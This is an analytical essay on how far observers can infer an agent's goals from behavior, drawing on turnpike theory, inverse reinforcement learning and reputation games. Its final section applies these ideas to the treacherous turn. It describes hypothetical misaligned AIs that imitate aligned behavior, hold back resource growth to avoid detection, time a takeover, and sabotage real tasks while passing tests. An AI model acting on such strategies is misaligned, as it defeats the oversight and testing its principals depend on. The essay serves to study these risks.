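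Finance has similar theorems for investors who care only about their final wealth. Kolokoltsov and Yang's survey describes one, credited to Huberman and Ross, about investors whose reluctance to gamble a given share of their wealth approaches the same level as they become very rich. If the horizon is distant, the best portfolio for each investor converges to the one that suits that common level, even if they feel quite differently about risk while their wealth is modest. Their similar portfolios hide only differences that fade at great wealth. Two investors who would still disagree about risk as billionaires need not hold similar portfolios at any stage.

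Agents with different goals can follow the same path, even without growth or patience, when every route or every shortest route to their goals passes through the same bottleneck. Travelers to Lima and Osaka, for example, both go to the airport first. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) studied how far an agent's actions reveal its goal and how someone could change the surroundings to reveal it sooner. They defined worst-case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear.

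Suppose an agent enters a corridor of eight cells and moves one cell at a time. The corridor then forks to a room on the left and a room on the right, each ten moves from the start. The first eight moves are the same for both rooms and the ninth shows which one the agent is heading for, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 8.

A second door at the entrance could open onto a separate path that leads only to the right-hand room and takes nine moves. An agent that wants that room and takes the shortest route would then use the new door at once, so an agent that walks into the corridor must want the left-hand room. This change would lower worst-case distinctiveness from 8 to 0 without changing the agents or their goals.

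This result depends on the agents taking a shortest route. If the new path also took ten moves, an agent bound for the right-hand room could still use the corridor, and worst-case distinctiveness would remain 8. It would also remain 8 if the new path took nine moves but agents accepted routes up to 20 percent longer than necessary, since the ten-move corridor route is only about 11 percent longer. An agent could then take one extra move to prevent an observer from identifying its goal for eight moves.

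An observer can also remove a route instead of adding one. In an example from *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid and wants to reach one of the two top corners. It can move up four times without revealing which corner it wants. Blocking the first upward move forces the robot to go left or right immediately, which reduces worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0. The paper also considers the opposite aim, protecting the robot's privacy. In the original grid, the robot could reveal its goal at once by starting with a sideways move, because that route is just as short. Removing four of the available moves forces it to take four uninformative steps first. Worst-case distinctiveness therefore measures how long a goal can stay hidden, and an agent that isn't trying to hide its goal may reveal it sooner.

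People often don't take the shortest route. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) calculate worst-case distinctiveness for a given model of behavior. The model may include a strong preference for immediate rewards, or it may come from data on human choices. Their method can unblock cells as well as block them, so it can add second doors. In experiments with human subjects, the altered environments made people's goals easier to recognize. When observers have only noisy readings of an agent's position, as in the navigation problem studied in *WoRD* (2026), they may need several steps beyond the fork to tell the goals apart.

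A bottleneck hides the goal for the same number of moves however long the plan is. If the rooms were a thousand moves beyond the fork, the corridor would still hide the goal for only eight moves, less than 1 percent of the trip. On a turnpike, a longer plan has a longer shared part, and the final stretch stays the same length. Anyone arguing that goals will stay hidden for most of a long accumulation phase must therefore rely on growth, a shared running reward, or a new bottleneck at every stage.

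### Known dates, random ends and thresholds

The calculations so far count back from a date the agent knows. An observer who also knows that date can work out when to start looking closely. Players in reputation games also tend to turn on one another shortly before a known end, but they do so because of what the other players believe about them.

A known date helps the observer only if the agent keeps to it. Some planners use a rolling horizon. They plan a hundred steps ahead, take the first step, and then make a new plan for the next hundred. Such an agent always acts as if the end were a hundred steps away. If the turnpike integer is 51, it never enters its final stretch, so its target never affects what it does.

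Other agents do not know when the end will come. Suppose that after each step the process continues with probability 0.95. The chance that it is still running after t steps is 0.95ᵗ, which is also the weight that a discount factor of 0.95 gives to a reward t steps away. A random end of this kind is therefore equivalent to discounting, as Piunovskiy notes. The agent has 20 more steps on average, however many it has already taken. Since the expected end never gets closer, neither the agent nor anyone else can foresee a final stretch.

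With a constant risk of ending, a terminal reward behaves like a running reward, and the paths no longer part late. In the hall example, suppose each step has a 5 percent chance of being the last. For the agent rewarded for ending in the red room, being there is then worth 5 a step on average, while working in the hall is worth 1. The agent should go to the red room at once, which makes its goal visible from the start. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the room is worth 0.5 a step and the agent should stay in the hall. It will probably still be working there at the end, without ever having shown its goal.

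When agents don't know when the end will come, they part late only if something warns them first. If two agents with different goals learned one step in advance that the end was coming, both would accumulate resources until the warning and then turn to their separate goals. An observer would see a sudden split but could not have predicted when it would happen.

The horizon might also be a level of resources, with an agent accumulating until it has enough to pursue its final goal and then starting to spend, whatever the date. If it needs a thousand times its initial stock, it gets there in 73 periods at 10 percent growth per period, and in 38 at 20 percent. Agents with different goals therefore diverge sooner when they grow faster, and an observer who has learned from slower agents how long the similar behavior lasts will expect the divergence too late.

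A change in the growth rate partway through has the same effect. After 50 periods of 10 percent growth per period, the stock is about 117 times its original size, and the agent has 23 periods to go. If growth then rises to 20 percent, it has only 12 to go.

Compound growth can also make the threshold look further away than it is. At 10 percent growth, the agent spends the first 48 of its 73 periods with less than a tenth of what it needs. When it has half, only about seven periods remain. An observer who judges the danger by the size of the stock will see little cause for concern during most of the accumulation, even if they have estimated the threshold correctly.

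Different goals may require different amounts. An agent that needs only ten times its initial stock would stop accumulating after 25 periods, while one that needs a thousand times its initial stock would continue until period 73. The agents with modest needs reveal themselves first, and those still accumulating late want the most, are waiting for something else, or have no plan to spend.

The threshold may move if strength is measured relative to others. Suppose an agent's stock grows by 10 percent a period while the resources of those who could stop it grow by 5 percent. A thousandfold gain in relative strength then takes 149 periods, compared with 73 if the others' resources stay constant. If both grow at the same rate, the agent never reaches the threshold, and an observer might watch it accumulate indefinitely without seeing what it would have done with an advantage.

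## What an observer can and cannot infer from behavior

An observer who can't foresee when an agent will leave the turnpike might still try to infer its target from what it does before leaving. Inverse reinforcement learning is the field of machine learning that studies this problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behavior that maximizes a reward function supplied by a programmer, while an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm starts from behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

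Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and describes what may be the largest application so far. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to improve the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

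Predicting behavior in new circumstances is harder. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data show little about what people would do under a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want and calculated from that how they would respond. Someone who has watched an agent gather resources faces a similar problem in predicting what it will do when it can spend them.

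### Why perfect data are not enough

A reward function that gives everything the same reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior. An observer who rules it out can still propose one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each state and 0 to everything else. This also fits the behavior perfectly without explaining it.

An observer can learn more from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study "entropy-regularized" agents, which get a bonus for keeping their choices varied, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Such an agent takes every action some of the time but favors the better ones. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often at a standard noise level. An observer can therefore use the frequencies to work out how much more the agent values one action than another.

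Even a precise measure of how much an agent prefers one action to another does not reveal why. Suppose a customer either deposits or spends money on each visit to a bank, and deposits on 90 percent of visits. Depositing is nine times as frequent as spending, so it must be worth more by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.20. A miser enjoys the act of depositing and gets the 2.20 immediately. A saver gets nothing immediately but 2.44 at the next step, when the bank pays out, which is worth 2.20 now at a discount factor of 0.9. After a million visits, an observer would know the 90 percent very precisely but still could not tell whether the customer was a miser or a saver.

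Cao and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ the noise level and β the discount factor. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the observed behavior and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β × (expected v in the next state).

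The observer knows everything on the right side of the equation except v, and the behavior gives no information about v. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behavior supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves one number per state undetermined. Setting v to zero everywhere gives an extreme miser, an agent whose future is worth the same whatever it does and who likes each action according to how often it takes it.

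The miser deposits money for its own sake, while the saver does it as a means to another goal. An observer cannot tell them apart from their behavior in one fixed setting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two reward functions that lead to the same behavior also generate the same data, so no method that uses only those data can distinguish them.

### Goals that fall into one class

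Skalse and Abate (2024) define this ambiguity precisely in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a behavioral model, a rule that assigns a behavior to each reward function. Two reward functions belong to the same class if the rule assigns them the same behavior. Unlimited observation can show which class the agent's reward function is in, but not which member of the class it is. The reward function is therefore only partially identifiable, unless its class has no other members, in which case it is fully identifiable.

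To apply this definition to a shared path, suppose the rule maps each target to the behavior an observer would see during the first 900 steps of a 1,000-step plan. If the final stretch lasts 51 steps, and each state before then has a single best action, all targets with the same running reward fall into one class. In the hall with the red and blue rooms, the class includes the agent that wants red, the one that wants blue and one that wants neither. The class splits only if the observer also sees the last step.

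Skalse and Abate prove that anything calculated from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. A summary of the first 900 steps, or a neural network trained to imitate them, therefore cannot contain information about the target that is not in the steps.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and Abate call a use of the inferred reward tolerant of ambiguity if every reward function that fits the behavior gives the same answer. Predicting the next step of accumulation is tolerant, but predicting what the agent will buy at the end is not. Rawat and Rust also describe work showing that some predictions about new circumstances hold for every reward function that fits the data, so an observer may be able to answer a particular question without identifying the goal.

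Where the agent goes also limits what an observer can learn. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides the freedom in v, behavior does not constrain the rewards for situations that the agent has no chance of reaching. An agent that is still accumulating resources may be years away from the situations in which its goal would matter.

### Adding up small differences

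Real agents seldom follow exactly the same path, so an observer might add up the small differences using Bayes' rule. The observer starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another and, after each step, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the step is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose an observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. The observer watches the agent accumulate resources for a hundred steps, each of which is 1.001 times as likely under A as under B. In the final stretch, each step is three times as likely under A.

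| Steps observed | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 of accumulation | 1.105 to 1 | 52.5% |
| The same and 1 of the final stretch | 3.3 to 1 | 76.8% |
| The same and 3 of the final stretch | 30 to 1 | 96.8% |
| The same and 5 of the final stretch | 269 to 1 | 99.6% |

A single step in the final stretch changes the odds an observer assigns to each possible goal far more than the hundred steps before it. The observer becomes confident about the agent's goal only when the agent is already spending its resources.

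If every step of accumulation really favored A by 1.001 to 1, about 4,600 steps would bring the probability of A to 99 percent. But the observer would need an extremely accurate model of both agents. An observer who thought each step favored B by 1.001 to 1 would be off by only 0.2 percent per step, and after the same 4,600 steps would be 99 percent sure of the wrong goal.

On a turnpike, a longer record doesn't give an observer this chance to tell agents apart, because the differences in their behavior shrink as the horizon gets further away. For example, two noisy agents might have the same running reward, a discount factor of 0.9 and terminal rewards that differ by at most 10.

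1. With k steps left, the difference in terminal rewards changes the value of any action by at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ.
2. At the standard noise level, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then at most twice that, or 20 × 0.9ᵏ.
3. Adding this up over all steps with 100 or more still to go gives at most 200 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.005.

Together, those steps can therefore move an observer from 50 percent confidence to no more than about 50.1 percent, whether there are a hundred steps or a billion. A longer plan adds steps at the beginning, which are further from the horizon and carry almost no information about the target.

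Accumulation is almost no help in telling A from B, but it is much better evidence against other kinds of goal. Let hypothesis C be that the agent has no use for accumulation, and suppose each accumulation step is half as likely under C as under A or B. Ten such steps reduce the odds of C relative to A and B by a factor of 1,024. An observer who began by thinking C a thousand times as likely as A and B combined would now think C about as likely as the other two combined.

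These probabilities cover only the goals the observer thought of. If the agent has a goal D not on the list, the observer may end up 99 percent sure of A merely because A predicts the behavior better than B and C do.

### What accumulation reveals

An observer can also learn about the agent's patience from the steps that rule out C. If the stock grows by 10 percent a period and can be spent at any time for a benefit proportional to its size, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.91 would spend it at once. An agent that keeps accumulating must have a discount factor of at least about 0.91. But a constant risk that the process will end has the same effect as discounting, so an observer may confuse the agent's patience with its expectations about that risk.

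How long an agent accumulates resources also indicates the scope of its goal, since agents with modest needs can stop sooner. But an observer can infer little from a long accumulation phase about which ambitious goal the agent has. An agent that wants a thousand hospitals and one that wants a thousand casinos could both still be accumulating.

An agent's choice of resources shows what it considers useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assumes a server wants to win the game and uses the direction of serves to infer how likely players thought each kind of serve was to succeed. On a turnpike, the best path is the same for all targets, so an observer can make a similar inference without knowing the target. An agent that gathers computing power rather than gold probably expects computing power to grow faster or to be easier to exchange later.

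All of these inferences assume that the agent gathers resources as a means to something else. A miser, which wants resources for their own sake, can look just like a patient planner as long as its surroundings don't change, even if it is impatient, has no plans and holds no particular view of what the resources are good for.

### Changing the horizon or the surroundings

The observer at the bank can tell the miser from the saver by changing the payout rule. Suppose the bank announces that it will pay out only half the time. The saver's reward for depositing drops from 2.20 to 1.10, so the saver deposits on 75 percent of visits, while the miser still deposits on 90 percent. About 50 to 65 visits under the new rule would typically be enough to favor the right explanation by 99 to 1, although a million visits under the old rule left the odds even.

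Comparing customers with different discount factors also works. A saver with a discount factor of 0.5 deposits on about 77 percent of visits, while an equally impatient miser deposits on 90 percent.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two entropy-regularized agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors or surroundings. It also covers a single agent that the observer watches in two settings. The argument has four steps:

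1. The behavior in one setting determines the reward function except for the unknown function v.
2. The behavior in the other setting determines the same reward function except for another unknown function, w.
3. The two expressions must agree for every state and action. With 10 states and 3 actions, this gives 30 equations for 20 unknown numbers.
4. If the settings differ enough, these equations determine v or w up to a constant, and with it the reward function.

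The remaining constant does not matter, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision. Two settings differ enough if no non-constant function v can change the rewards in one setting exactly as some non-constant function w changes them in the other. This usually requires actions with sufficiently varied consequences. If the settings are nearly alike, the equations may have only one solution in theory, but small errors in measuring the behavior can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

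A longer record of the same behavior repeats equations the observer already has, so it makes the estimates more precise but does not determine v. A new setting adds equations, and explanations that fit the old behavior equally well may predict different behavior there.

Agents on a turnpike reach the final stretch sooner when their horizon is shorter. The planners in the two-good economy differ only in their last period, so an observer who watches for a thousand periods would see each planner's target once if the planner follows a single thousand-period plan, and a thousand times if the planner follows a thousand one-period plans.

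A change in circumstances can reveal that two planners have different goals while the long plan continues. If someone offers each planner one extra unit of either good in the third period, to be delivered at the horizon, the offer does not affect how they should build up their stocks, so they continue along the same path. But the planner who wants good 1 asks for good 1, and the other asks for good 2. Their choices reveal the difference even though their production stays identical until the last period. Economists similarly use survey questions to distinguish people's motives for saving, and AI researchers have tried to distinguish between a language model's possible goals by changing what it believes.

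A new setting helps the observer only if it settles a question that the earlier setting left open. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Feedback from one layout is enough to find a reward function that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other leaves an ambiguity that can lead to mistakes in the first.

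An observer who doesn't already know the agents' discount factors needs to watch more agents to infer their reward function. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, tried to infer the reward function and the discount factors together. In their simplest test problem, two agents were not enough. For every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward function explained both agents perfectly, and about 40 percent of these functions worked badly in new tasks. With three agents, a reward function could fit only if the discount factors were the true ones, and the same was true in the two other test problems. However, the researchers knew that the agents shared a reward function, which an observer of unfamiliar agents would have to establish first.

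*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an observer knows how an agent values its actions and tries to recover the agent's model of the world. The paper proves that observing several goals can be enough to recover this model, but observing several discount factors, or levels of patience, usually is not.

### What the agent has to be like

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agents' probabilities of acting in every state. One long record of an endless process can supply these probabilities, because a noisy agent eventually tries everything within reach. If the plan has a fixed end, the observer needs many separate runs to estimate them, but an agent that spends its stock once and irreversibly provides only one run.

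Another theorem covers plans with a fixed end and a terminal reward. If the running reward stays the same over time and the available paths are varied enough, an observer can recover the running reward up to a constant from the agent's behavior. But the theorem assumes that the terminal reward is known, and that is what someone watching an agent accumulate resources wants to find out.

Errors about how the agent makes decisions can be serious. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who uses a common model of noisy choice can misjudge the amount of noise and still rank all courses of action correctly. But even a slight error about the discount factor or the surroundings can lead to a very wrong reward function. At the bank, an observer might believe that a second customer has a discount factor of 0.5 when it is really 0.9. If this customer is a saver, they will deposit on 90 percent of visits,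 and the observer will conclude that they are a miser. The observer will make the same mistake if the bank cuts its payouts and the saver hasn't heard.

A reward function learned in one setting may fail in another. Skalse and Abate prove that if two settings differ in even one state, behavior in one cannot guarantee correct predictions in the other. The reward functions that fit that behavior always include some that are as far apart as possible in the other setting, by the paper's measure. This is a worst-case result, and a typical guess may do much better. The proof also allows the reward to depend on what happens after an action, whereas Cao and colleagues let it depend only on the state and the action. If the reward depends on the result of an action, the same action can have a different average reward in each setting, and the equations from the two settings no longer describe one reward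 function.

People often don't discount the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes an agent that gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once the agent is at the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

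Agents whose preferences change over time can deal with the change in different ways. A "resolute" agent buys a gym membership and sticks to its plan to exercise. A "naïve" one buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A "sophisticated" one foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function, but an observer who assumed constant discounting might conclude that the naïve agent likes owning memberships and the sophisticated one doesn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data from agents like these generally leave the reward function too ambiguous to predict what an agent with the same rewards but a different way of discounting would do.

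An observer might hope to learn both an agent's goal and how it makes decisions from the same behavior. Skalse and Abate recount a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner that does this while preferring simple explanations will always have some useless ones available. For example, an agent that wants A and always chooses the best action for it behaves exactly like an agent that wants the opposite of A and always chooses the worst action for that goal. The observer therefore needs some assumption about the agent's competence that comes from a source other than this behavior.

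An agent's goals are no easier to infer when it never makes mistakes, because its behavior then shows only which action it considers best, not by how much. Cao and colleagues mention work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer can still recover such an agent's reward function, up to scale and a constant, by choosing suitable environments for it. That result covers rewards that depend only on the state.

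Changing the time horizon helps reveal an agent's final goal only if the agent's own horizon changes. An observer can set a deadline for a task, but an agent whose final goal lies beyond the task will still be accumulating resources when the deadline arrives. It may finish a thousand short tasks in the way that brings it the most money or trust, and the observer will have seen only behavior that agents with different goals share.

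Finally, the agent has to respond to the change as its goal requires. A saver who wanted to pass for a miser could keep depositing on 90 percent of visits after the bank cut its payouts. A planner who wanted good 1 could ask for good 2. Each would lose something by pretending, but the pretense would be worthwhile if being recognized would lead to a greater loss.

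## The treacherous turn: sharing a path versus imitating one

A saver who poses as a miser gives something up to mislead an observer, while two planners on the same turnpike behave alike without sacrifice or deception. Either situation could explain why people can learn little about a weak AI's goal from its good behavior, but the two explanations differ on when the behavior will change and what might reveal the goal sooner. Bostrom's treacherous turn, the best-known argument of this kind, draws on both.

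### Bostrom's argument

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, presents the argument as a story. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents, engineers trace these to the machines' poor judgment, and smarter machines have fewer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. Its behavior keeps improving as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and disaster follows.

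The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. The AI has a final goal that people would not accept.
2. While the AI is weak, people can shut it down or change its goal.
3. The AI understands this, and it cares about what happens after the tests are over.
4. It can expect to achieve more of its goal by cooperating until nobody can stop it than by pursuing the goal openly now.
5. It eventually becomes strong enough that nobody can stop it.

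If all five premises are true, the AI cooperates while it is weak and later strikes "without warning or provocation". Sandbox tests cannot rule this out, because this AI and one with a harmless goal would both pass them. If the third premise is false, the AI misbehaves in the sandbox, where people can still correct it. If only the fifth is false, it cooperates indefinitely and its bad goal never matters.

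Bostrom adds that a turn need not begin with a plan to deceive. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, as the sponsor intended. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has nothing to hide. If it is too powerful to stop by then, it never needs to hide anything. In another variant, an AI that expects its makers to replace it with a system that has a similar goal might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers trust its successor more.

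The LessWrong wiki article *Treacherous Turn* describes two thresholds that an AI might cross. Until it can take what it wants by force, which is the first threshold, it does best by trading and cooperating with others. The second is the point at which it can resist its programmers and no longer has to appear friendly to avoid being shut down. Only the second threshold involves pretense, because an AI that trades honestly when force would fail is not pretending to trade.

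### When an aligned agent would accumulate too

An agent is aligned if its final goal is what its principals (the people it works for) want it to achieve. Whether a misaligned agent has to pretend depends largely on what an aligned agent would do in its place.

Suppose an AI manages a pension fund that will pay out in thirty years. An aligned manager makes the fund grow as fast as it safely can. A misaligned manager that plans to seize the money at the end does the same, because a larger fund also serves its own goal. It can choose the same investments and file the same truthful reports, and it doesn't need to lie unless the trustees ask about its plans.

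The two managers still differ in some side decisions. If the trustees ask the manager to design the controls on withdrawals, an aligned manager has no reason to leave a gap in them. A misaligned one must either leave a gap that somebody may find or design controls that keep it from taking the money. The trustees would probably learn more about the manager's goal from those controls than from thirty years of investment returns.

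Suppose an AI does the bookkeeping for an office whose workload grows by 4 percent a period. An aligned bookkeeper would want its computing power to grow at the same rate. A misaligned one could build up its own resources at 10 percent a period, but anyone who noticed would know that something was wrong, so to pass as aligned it has to keep to 4 percent. After ten periods it has 1.48 times its original stock instead of 2.59 times, about 43 percent less than it could have had. The shortfall is 67 percent after twenty periods and 94 percent after fifty.

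This loss affects when the agent turns. Suppose the bookkeeper's chance of a successful turn starts at 5 percent and rises by 3 percentage points each period. If it fails, it loses everything. If it succeeds, its stock grows by 10 percent a period until a distant horizon. Each further period of modesty reduces its final stock by about 5.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile only while its chance of success rises by more than about 5.8 percent of its current level. The rise from 50 to 53 percent is just large enough, but the next rise, to 56 percent, is too small, so the bookkeeper turns after 16 periods, with a 53 percent chance of success.

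The pension manager loses nothing by waiting, so if its chances were the same as the bookkeeper's, it would wait 32 periods, until success was certain. People would then have no chance of stopping it, compared with a nearly even chance of stopping the bookkeeper. A misaligned agent that shares the aligned agent's path can therefore turn later and from a stronger position than one that has to imitate that path.

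A longer plan keeps agents on a turnpike for longer, but it can make an imitator turn sooner. Suppose the bookkeeper's chance of success never changes and it can spend its stock freely at the horizon. It then has no reason to delay turning, so it either turns at once or stays modest to the end. With ten periods to go, it turns at once if its chance of success is above 57 percent. With fifty periods to go, a chance above 6 percent is enough, because staying modest for that long would leave it with very little of what it could have had.

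Principals can put the manager in the bookkeeper's position by forbidding any AI to accumulate more than its task needs. Accumulating more would then be a sign of misalignment, and a misaligned manager would have to forgo it to imitate an aligned one. But the principals would also lose the faster growth that an aligned manager could have given them. Such a rule makes little sense for a pension fund, whose whole purpose is to grow.

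### Reputation games

Economists worked out how long imitation can last well before anyone applied the question to AI. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open a shop. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it gets b, which is between 0 and 1, when the store gives way, and b − 1 when the store starts a price war. The store gets a, which is more than 1, if the competitor stays out, 0 if the store gives way, and −1 if the store fights.

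Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the store gains nothing by fighting early competitors to frighten off later ones. In the last town it has nobody left to frighten, so it gives way. A fight in the second-to-last town therefore cannot change what happens in the last one, so the store gives way in both, and so on back to the first town.

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having competitors believe there is a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. An ordinary, "weak" store can then gain by behaving as a strong one would. With n towns left, counting the present one, a competitor stays out if the probability that the store is strong is above bⁿ.

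Take a probability of 1 percent and set b, the entry parameter, to 1/2. Since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8 percent and (1/2)⁶ about 1.6 percent, competitors stay out as long as at least seven towns remain. In a game with a thousand towns, this is what happens:

- In the first 993 towns, a weak store would certainly fight. The competitors know this and stay out.
- In the next town, with seven left, a weak store would fight with a probability of 64 percent, which is still enough to keep the competitor out.
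- With six towns left, the competitor enters. A weak store gives way with a probability of 69 percent and so reveals what it is. If it fights, the competitors' belief that it is strong rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent.
- Each later fight at least doubles that belief. A weak store that is still fighting gives way in the last town at the latest.

The competitors' belief stays at exactly 1 percent for 994 towns. Even if an early competitor had entered by mistake, the competitors would have learned nothing from the fight, because a weak store and a strong one would both have fought.

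The limit of seven comes from Bayes' rule. A competitor enters only if it thinks the store will give way with a probability of at least 1 − b, here one half. If the store fights after all, the belief that it is strong must at least double. Starting from 1 percent, it can double only six times before the next doubling would take it above 100 percent. So at most seven competitors can be willing to enter while the store keeps fighting, however many towns there are. The number depends on the starting belief and on b:

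| Initial belief that the store is strong | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 1% | 3 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 66 |
| One in a million | 9 | 20 | 132 |

At b = 0.5, even a one-in-a-million suspicion sustains the imitation until the last 20 stages. With no suspicion, Selten's argument applies and the imitation never starts.

The store also has to be patient. A weak store gives way at the first challenge if its discount factor for later towns is below 1/(a + 1), where a is its payoff from a town without a competitor. If a is 2, the limit is one third, and at a discount factor above one half the store behaves much as it would without discounting.

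Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results for firms that differ in how much a price war costs them. Competitors in their model suspect that a firm may simply follow a rule, such as always fighting. Firms for which fighting is expensive stop imitating this rule first, and the others stop as fewer towns remain. A single failure to fight permanently ends a firm's reputation. If competitors never challenge a firm that is sure to fight, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 will accept an early loss of up to nine times what it gains by keeping a town to itself. With a discount factor of 0.5, it will accept a loss only as large as that gain. The misaligned bookkeeper faces the same kind of choice, and in a population of such agents, those with the most to lose by staying modest would tend to turn earliest.

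### An enemy who acts like a friend

Unlike the chain store, which pretends to be more dangerous than it is, a misaligned AI would pretend to be less dangerous. This is closer to the problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), where one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. The other agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then gains by exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in the work that followed Sobel's, trust-building usually comes first and exploitation later, which destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy with a secret source leaves the information unused for a while so that the target will think the spy knows nothing and act more openly.

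Suppose an enemy poses as a friendly adviser. It loses 1 unit in each period it gives good advice, because the advice helps its target. It can gain an amount equal to the current stakes by lying, but only once, because nobody will believe it again. The stakes are 100 and grow by 10 percent a period. To an enemy with a discount factor of 0.95, a lie in the next period is worth 104.5 now, so it accepts the 1-unit loss and waits. If growth slows permanently to 5 percent, the next period's lie is worth only 99.75, and it lies at once. So an enemy can turn when people begin to extend trust more slowly, even if it has not become any stronger.

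*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models how to arrange the stakes when an adviser reports to a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both is to begin with unimportant decisions and raise the stakes over time. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to act as if unbiased, at least some of the time, to keep receiving good information. The larger the possible bias, the less important the first decisions are and the faster the stakes rise.

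Developers use a similar method when they give an AI more responsibility step by step. The method can get useful work out of a partner who is only pretending, but it doesn't necessarily expose one. The adviser in the model doesn't want to expose a biased partner at the outset, because both gain from working together first. The largest decisions come last, when an impostor has the least reason to keep pretending. This may be acceptable when the last decision concerns a retail price, but it is a poor arrangement when that decision could be irreversible.

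Pretending can also fail by accident. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a 2026 model of double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, finds that their position always collapses eventually, partly because the risk of exposure accumulates. An impostor with a 1 percent chance of slipping in each period has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 periods and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500. The pension manager runs no such risk while it invests, because it isn't pretending.

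### Similar limits, different remedies

Radner's theorem and the chain-store game both limit how long the distinctive behavior lasts, and neither limit depends on the length of the plan. In growth theory, each period off the turnpike multiplies the final value by a factor below 1, and the best plan's value cannot fall below a certain level. In the chain-store game, each fight with a willing competitor multiplies the believed probability that the store is strong by at least 1/b, and that probability cannot exceed 1. In both cases, the maximum number of such periods is the logarithm of a fixed ratio divided by the logarithm of the factor per period.

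The causes are unrelated. Radner's planners would stay on the turnpike even if no one else existed, whereas the chain store fights because of what its competitors will believe. The turnpike integer depends on an agent's patience and rewards, while the number seven depends on how suspicious the competitors are and how much they gain by entering.

An impostor would have no reason to keep imitating if it thought no one was watching. Hidden monitoring, decoys and tests that look like real work can therefore expose imitation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it for 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant that can recognize the tests will pass them and can then sabotage all the real tasks.

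If the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, it has to sabotage both at the same rate. If it wants to sabotage as many real tasks as possible, its best rate is about one in a thousand. At that rate, it has only a 37 percent chance of passing the tests, and it sabotages 3.7 real tasks on average, counting the cases in which the company never uses it. The tests greatly reduce the harm it can do, even though they don't identify its goal.

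The pension manager invests the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so such tests would reveal nothing about its investments. To learn about its target, the trustees would have to change its horizon or offer it choices that matter only after the payout.

In the chain-store game, competitors learn nothing from challenging the store early, because it still has many towns in which to profit from its reputation. They learn much more from a challenge with three towns left. To expose an impostor, evaluators would similarly need to convince it that little of its future depends on its reputation, for instance because they are about to retire it. But the impostor may not believe them, or may expect a successor to pursue its goal.

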